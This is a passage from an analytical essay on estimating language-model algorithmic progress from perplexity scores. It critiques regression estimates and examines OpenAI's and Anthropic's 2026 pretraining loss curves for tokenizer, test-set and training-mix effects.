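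All three totals are slower than Ho and colleagues' estimates. Drift is one possible reason, but there are several others. If drift were the only reason, it would account for 26% to 36% of the trend behind the 8.4-month estimate and 46% to 54% of the trend behind the revised 6.1-month estimate.

**Different innovations.** The factor of 3,360 leaves out better data and tokenizers because Gundlach and colleagues consider the estimates for them too uncertain. Including their rough values, about 3 for data and 1.6 for tokenizers, would raise the total to about 16,000 and shorten the doubling time to 9.4 months. That total may be too high, because innovations can overlap. In their tests, all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. Using sequences of 128 tokens also leaves out most of the benefit of longer context, which Ho and colleagues' scores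 include.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the 2023 compute level from an experiment whose largest training runs used tens of thousands of times less compute. Varying the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's scaling exponents by up to 25% either way, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, changes the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. The doubling time then ranges from 8.7 to 14.8 months, and the lower end is close to Ho and colleagues' 8.4 months.

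*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Ho and colleagues' rate is mostly an artefact of gains that grow with scale. Suppose that algorithms did not change after 2018, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times as large at 2025's scale as at 2018's. The regression could then show a tenfold gain from algorithms over seven years, or one doubling every 25 months. Its results would differ from those of small-scale experiments even if every perplexity score were perfect.

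Whitfill's first-pass correction for selection, the link between labs' methods and their use of data, is a factor of nine, which would lengthen the efficiency doubling time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Patel and Han's results make such a large correction implausible, at least for 2019 to 2025, because efficiency rose 44-fold in their experiment, while the correction implies that it would have only about doubled.

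Patel and Han measured the gain from data on benchmark questions, and the same corpora might improve predictions of Wikipedia articles by a larger or smaller amount. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text as well.

The disagreement over the transformer shows how hard it is to separate these causes. At about 10²² operations, Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer made training 8.4 times as efficient, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate 352 times at a similar scale. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60 times to Ho and colleagues, but that seems to be a machine translation result that Ho and colleagues quote from other researchers.) Scoring differences could explain part of the gap, because non-overlapping windows and leftover artefacts make transformers look worse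 in the published scores, and neither applies in a matched experiment. But Ho and colleagues' equation also gives the transformer a fixed percentage cut in loss, so any advantage that grows with scale shows up in other terms. Either effect would lower the regression's estimate.

Agreement would not prove that the scores are sound either, since a bias from drift could cancel a bias from selection. The experiments are better evidence about progress itself. They show that methods and data improved a great deal under a fixed measurement, so drift can't explain all of the estimated progress. But the experiments differ from the regression in too many other ways to show how large the drift is.

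### Measuring the drift directly

To isolate the drift, an analyst has to change only the scores, by rescoring a sample of the 231 models under one protocol. The published loss minus the new loss is the error in each published score. Fitting this error as a function of date, dataset size, parameters and benchmark gives c_Y and c_D, which are used in the correction formula.

This doesn't take many models, because the errors vary much less than the losses. Suppose the errors typically vary by 0.15 nats around their trend, the sample is spread evenly over 11 years, and the correlation between date and dataset size is 0.7. With thirty models, the standard error of c_Y would be about 0.012 nats a year, or 11% of the trend. That is precise enough to detect a drift share of 30%, but not 10%. A hundred models would reduce the standard error to about 6% of the trend.

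The weights of most older models are hard to find, but many LSTMs trained on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 are small enough to retrain with little compute if their code is public. The analyst should first check that the retrained model reproduces the published score under the original procedure, so that a failed replication isn't mistaken for a scoring error. The analyst should also choose models at random within groups of similar date and size. Otherwise the sample will over-represent models with public code and well-documented evaluations, whose scores are probably the least likely to need correcting.

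Rescoring would remove errors in unit, preprocessing and stride, but not the effects of training data. A model that trained on the test articles keeps its advantage under any protocol, so the analyst would still have to flag such models and fit the equation with and without them.

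## Checking a loss curve published by a developer

A developer that scores all its models on one fixed text avoids many of the problems with WikiText and Penn Treebank scores, because nobody has to guess whether two papers used the same file or stride. But outsiders can't see the text, so they depend on the developer's description of the test.

OpenAI published such a series in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure for all developers and released the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 as a first step. These losses come from base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems. The test text is code from OpenAI's codebase.

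The first two losses in the table come from KIberblick's German news report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and the rest come from 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 |
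| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Two days later, the evaluation organisation METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded the unreleased model, and including it would probably have made the second line steeper. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 4 to 10 times.

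The earlier rate is an average over a period in which the loss fell unevenly. Most of the fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released a few months apart. From GPT-4 to o3, about two years later, the loss fell by only 0.008. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored about the same.

Part of that plateau may come from how the chart dates its models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, probably because they share a base model. If they do, o1 adds a later point to the chart without a new pretraining run, which makes the trend look flatter than OpenAI's progress in pretraining research. The 13 models would then provide fewer than 13 independent measurements.

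### The unit and the tokenizer

The chart's label, "log-perplexity", doesn't specify what the loss is divided by. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads it as a loss in nats per token.

The values fit a loss measured in nats per token. If they were in bits per byte, GPT-4's 0.91 on code would be worse than the 0.56 to 0.80 that Greene measured for Qwen3 models on recent English prose, even though code is usually easier to predict per byte. At about four bytes per token, 0.91 nats per token is only 0.33 bits per byte, which is plausible for code.

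If the loss is per token, a change of tokenizer changes the scale. Mowshowitz reports the concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch from a tokenizer called cl100k, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to one called o200k for GPT-4o. The newer vocabulary is about twice as large, so it should need fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token:

new loss per token = old loss per token / (1 − fraction of tokens saved)

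With 2.4% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.91 becomes 0.91 / 0.976, or 0.932. The increase of 0.022 nats would hide a full year of progress at the earlier rate.

The tokenizer switch came near the middle of the earlier period, where a one-time change has the largest effect on the slope of a fitted line. The table converts the later models' losses to the old tokenizer's scale for several possible reductions in token count. It assumes that the models are spread evenly from late 2022 to February 2026 and that all models since GPT-4o use the same tokenizer.

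| Tokens saved by the new tokenizer | Rise in a loss of 0.91 | Earlier fall per year, corrected | Later fall per year, corrected | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.022 | 0.156 | 7.1 times |
| 2.4% | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.152 | 4.8 times |
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.042 | 0.148 | 3.5 times |
| 10% | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.140 | 2.2 times |

The objection matters a good deal for the claim that progress became seven times as fast, because even a small correction would change the slower, earlier trend by a large percentage. OpenAI has published both tokenizers, so anyone can run them on a large public codebase and estimate the reduction in token count. The ratio of token counts would probably be similar on OpenAI's private code.

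The tokenizer explains much less of the fall since February 2026. If prediction did not improve, the loss per token would fall only if the same code were split into more tokens. For a fall of 0.156 nats a year, the token count would have to grow by about 17% a year when the loss is 0.91 and about 20% a year when it is 0.76. A single switch to a much finer tokenizer could produce one large drop, but not a decline that continues from model to model. It would also make the models slower and more expensive to run on code, which would be a strange choice for a company that sells coding tools.

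None of these corrections apply if OpenAI already divides by bytes or converts every loss to one tokenizer's scale. OpenAI could settle the question by stating which denominator it uses.

### The size of the test set

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges the amount of held-out data is small.

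Detecting a smaller difference between two models requires a larger test set. When both are scored on the same code, an unusually hard file is hard for both, so only the variation in the difference between their losses matters. Suppose that this difference has a standard deviation of about 1 nat across tokens, and that ten neighbouring tokens carry only as much information as one independent token, because code within a file is repetitive. The standard error of the difference in average loss is then about 0.03 nats for a test set of 10,000 tokens, 0.01 for 100,000 and 0.003 for a million.

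Even 10,000 tokens would be enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra predicts this code better than GPT-4.5, since their losses differ by 0.115 nats, but too few to measure a year of the earlier trend. With 100,000 tokens, a year's fall at the earlier rate is about twice the standard error, and the gap of 0.002 nats between o1 and o3 is too small to distinguish from random error. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the recent fall, but it could make both the earlier rate and the speed-up quite uncertain.

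A small test set can also be unrepresentative. If much of it comes from a few projects, a model trained on the libraries they use gets a lower loss, and so does every later model trained on those libraries. Adding tokens from the same projects would shrink the standard error without making the test set more representative.

Another problem is that researchers who repeatedly choose between training methods by their loss on one test set gradually select methods that suit that text, even if no model trains on it. This happens more easily with smaller test sets. OpenAI could check for this by scoring the same models on a second sample of its code that nobody has used to make such choices.

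### Whether the test code could have entered training

Private code is much less likely than Wikipedia to have leaked into the training data, because web crawlers can't collect it. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the company's own account, reports that OpenAI deliberately kept its internal code repository out of the training mix to use as held-out data. That account concerns GPT-4.5, so it covers the models before the acceleration better than those after it.

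Excluding the repository doesn't necessarily exclude everything in it. Companies often copy open-source libraries into their own repositories, and those libraries also appear in many places on the web. OpenAI also publishes some of its own code. OpenAI has both the test text and the training data, so it could search for matching passages, as GPT-2's developers did, which would find both kinds of overlap.

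The overlap would have to be large to explain the recent fall by itself. A model with a loss of 0.876 nats on code it has not seen and 0.05 on code it has memorised would need to have memorised about 14% of the test tokens to average 0.761. That much overlap seems unlikely in a text that OpenAI maintains for this purpose, though partial familiarity with more of the code could have the same effect.

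The age and authorship of the code also affect the losses. If engineers wrote the test code in 2025, it uses libraries and conventions that postdate GPT-3.5's training data, so part of the newer models' advantage comes from more recent training data. If they wrote some of it with the help of OpenAI's models, later models may predict it well because they have learned similar patterns. A search for copied passages would not detect either effect, but OpenAI could look for them by comparing losses on files of different ages.

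### Whether later models trained on more code

Ord raised the more serious objection that a test on code makes recent models look better than they are, because developers have emphasized code more in training. Raschka, who sees the chart as evidence that pretraining is still improving, also mentions the amount of code in the training mix as a possible source of gains.

A change in training data could be large enough to explain the fall in loss. In the experiment from *The Pile*, changing only the training corpus changed a model's loss on WikiText by 0.39 nats per token, more than the fall from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model. A rough calculation for code gives a similar result. Experiments with a fixed training method suggest that doubling the data removes about 23% of the part of the loss that comes from limited data. If that part was 0.3 nats for code at the start of 2026, training on four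 times as much code would remove 0.12 nats, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

A fourfold increase is large for a company that already trained on a lot of code, but a smaller increase, or better-chosen code, could still explain part of the fall. The resulting models would be better at predicting code, so the measurement would be correct, but it would be a mistake to treat the fall as progress in pretraining generally. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the same models' losses on prose or mathematics.

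The closest thing to a direct reply is Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, from November 2026. Ivanov tested 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured their base models' losses on three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each made up of three datasets. All the text dates from after every model's training cutoff, and Ivanov normalised the losses so that they don't depend on the tokenizer, which removes two of the doubts about OpenAI's chart.

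The losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, so models that predicted new code well also tended to predict new web text well. Losses on the nine individual datasets were correlated too, but not always as strongly.

Ivanov's main purpose was to find out how much models improve for reasons other than a lower loss. The measure of ability was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Ivanov fitted it to loss and release date:

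index = a − b × loss + c × years

The equation explains 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the rise at fixed loss was 52% as fast as the overall rise (35% to 75%). The main result was about the same with each of Ivanov's three mixes.

That stability is better evidence about Ord's objection than the correlation is. Suppose developers had shifted towards code, so that loss on code fell by d nats a year more than loss on web text. In a fit based on code, the falling loss would then account for more of the improvement and the passage of time for less, and the yearly term would be c − b × d instead of c. Since the choice of mix hardly changed the result, d was probably small for these 19 models.

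The correlation alone would be weaker evidence, because the largest of these models has over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and larger models predict every kind of text better. If losses on web text vary by 0.15 nats between models, and losses on code vary by a further, unrelated 0.04 nats, the correlation is still 0.97. A shift of 0.04 nats would equal nearly two years of OpenAI's earlier trend, but only about three months of the later one.

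Ivanov concludes that the emphasis on code doesn't matter much, which seems right for open-weight models. Extending this to OpenAI means assuming that OpenAI changed its training mix no more than the makers of those models did. Only the last five or six months of Ivanov's period fall after the break in OpenAI's curve, and none of the 19 models is on that curve. An average over three code datasets is also weak evidence about one company's codebase, because individual datasets agreed less well.

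Some explanations have nothing to do with measurement. For example, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that two years of delayed pretraining work arrived at once.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with the losses of Anthropic's models. 机器之心 lists the values from the chart:

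| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Latest released | 0.237 |
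| Internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

Claude's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean that Claude predicts code three times as well. Citing Kaplan's post, Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units. A loss per byte, for instance, is several times smaller than a loss per token.

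The two curves are not enough to separate the difficulty of the text from the quality of the model. GPT-4o's loss is 3.24 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out at about the same time. The ratio is 3.21 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, and 3.25 for the two companies' November internal models. These ratios would appear if the companies were level and their units differed by a factor of 3.2, but they would also appear if OpenAI's code were harder to predict and its models better, or the reverse.

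oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the companies measure loss on their own code and that only the slopes can be compared. Even that needs care, because a slope in nats per token is also larger than the same slope in nats per byte. Percentage changes avoid this problem. Taking the mid-2024 models as 100, the two curves look like this:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
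| March 2023 (GPT-4, Claude 1) | 101 | 112 |
| Mid-2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 100 | 100 |
| Spring 2026 (GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview) | about 97 | 90 |
| Latest released (GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2) | 84 | 85 |
| November 2026, internal | 81 | 81 |

The entry for GPT-5.5 is based on Mowshowitz's remark that it scored similarly to GPT-4.5. The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each fell by about 19% between mid-2024 and November 2026, but Anthropic's fell more evenly. More than half of the decline for Anthropic's models had happened by spring 2026, while most of OpenAI's came afterwards.

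Equal percentages need not mean equal progress, because each text has its own irreducible loss, which nobody knows. Suppose it were 0.5 on OpenAI's code and 0.1 on Anthropic's. From mid-2024 to November 2026, OpenAI would then have removed 43% of its reducible loss and Anthropic 30%. With other values, the order could be reversed. According to KIberblick, Pachocki concedes that the irreducible loss is unknown and that results are hard to compare between companies.

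Anthropic's curve still reduces some of the doubts about OpenAI's. Claude's loss also fell faster in 2026, on different code and presumably with a different tokenizer. A quirk of OpenAI's small test set, or a leak of OpenAI's code, would not affect Claude's loss. Anthropic's curve weakens Ord's objection less, because both companies test on code and both could have trained on more of it.

Whatever test text is used, both curves also miss some differences in capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them but scores 137, below o1 and o3. The three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 score about 130, 133 and 140. These differences come mostly from reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured.

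### What a shared test would require

To compare the companies' losses directly, someone would have to score their models on the same text. Neither company is likely to hand its private code to the other, so an outside body would have to hold the text. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could run a common test inside each company, on released and unreleased models, without the text or the models leaving the building. The test would need:

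- several kinds of text, reported separately, so that a shift towards code shows up as a gap between code and prose
- text written after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison, and kept secret until it is retired
- enough text for a standard error well below the yearly change of interest, with the error published next to each loss
- the total loss and the number of bytes, so that anyone can calculate bits per byte
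- the same context length in bytes and the same stride for every model
- an agreed stage of training at which to measure the loss
- the compute used to train each base model

The stage of training matters because developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, near the end of pretraining, and this lowers the loss. Kaplan warns that a developer could change that schedule, add other training objectives or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format, and so report a higher loss without making the finished model worse. Developers would have a reason to do this if regulators or an agreement between companies limited how low the loss could go. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but can be arbitrarily capable.

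Compute is on the list because a loss curve can't be converted into a doubling time without it. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Anthropic has disclosed a little more about compute than OpenAI has. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. An upper limit that covers only most of the models isn't enough for a regression.

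The evaluators also have to replace the test text as newer models' training data comes to include it, and the old and new texts will probably differ in difficulty. They could measure the difference by scoring a few older models on both. If those models' loss is 5% lower on the new text, part of any drop in the latest model's loss comes from the text being easier.

As an easier first step that requires no shared text, OpenAI and Anthropic could each run the same dozen open-weight models on their own private code and publish the losses in bits per byte. If every open model had a 10% higher loss on OpenAI's code than on Anthropic's, readers would know roughly how much harder OpenAI's test is and could adjust the two curves. The more this difference varied among the open models, the less reliable the adjustment would be. If the variation were larger than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable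 5.2, the comparison could not rank them.
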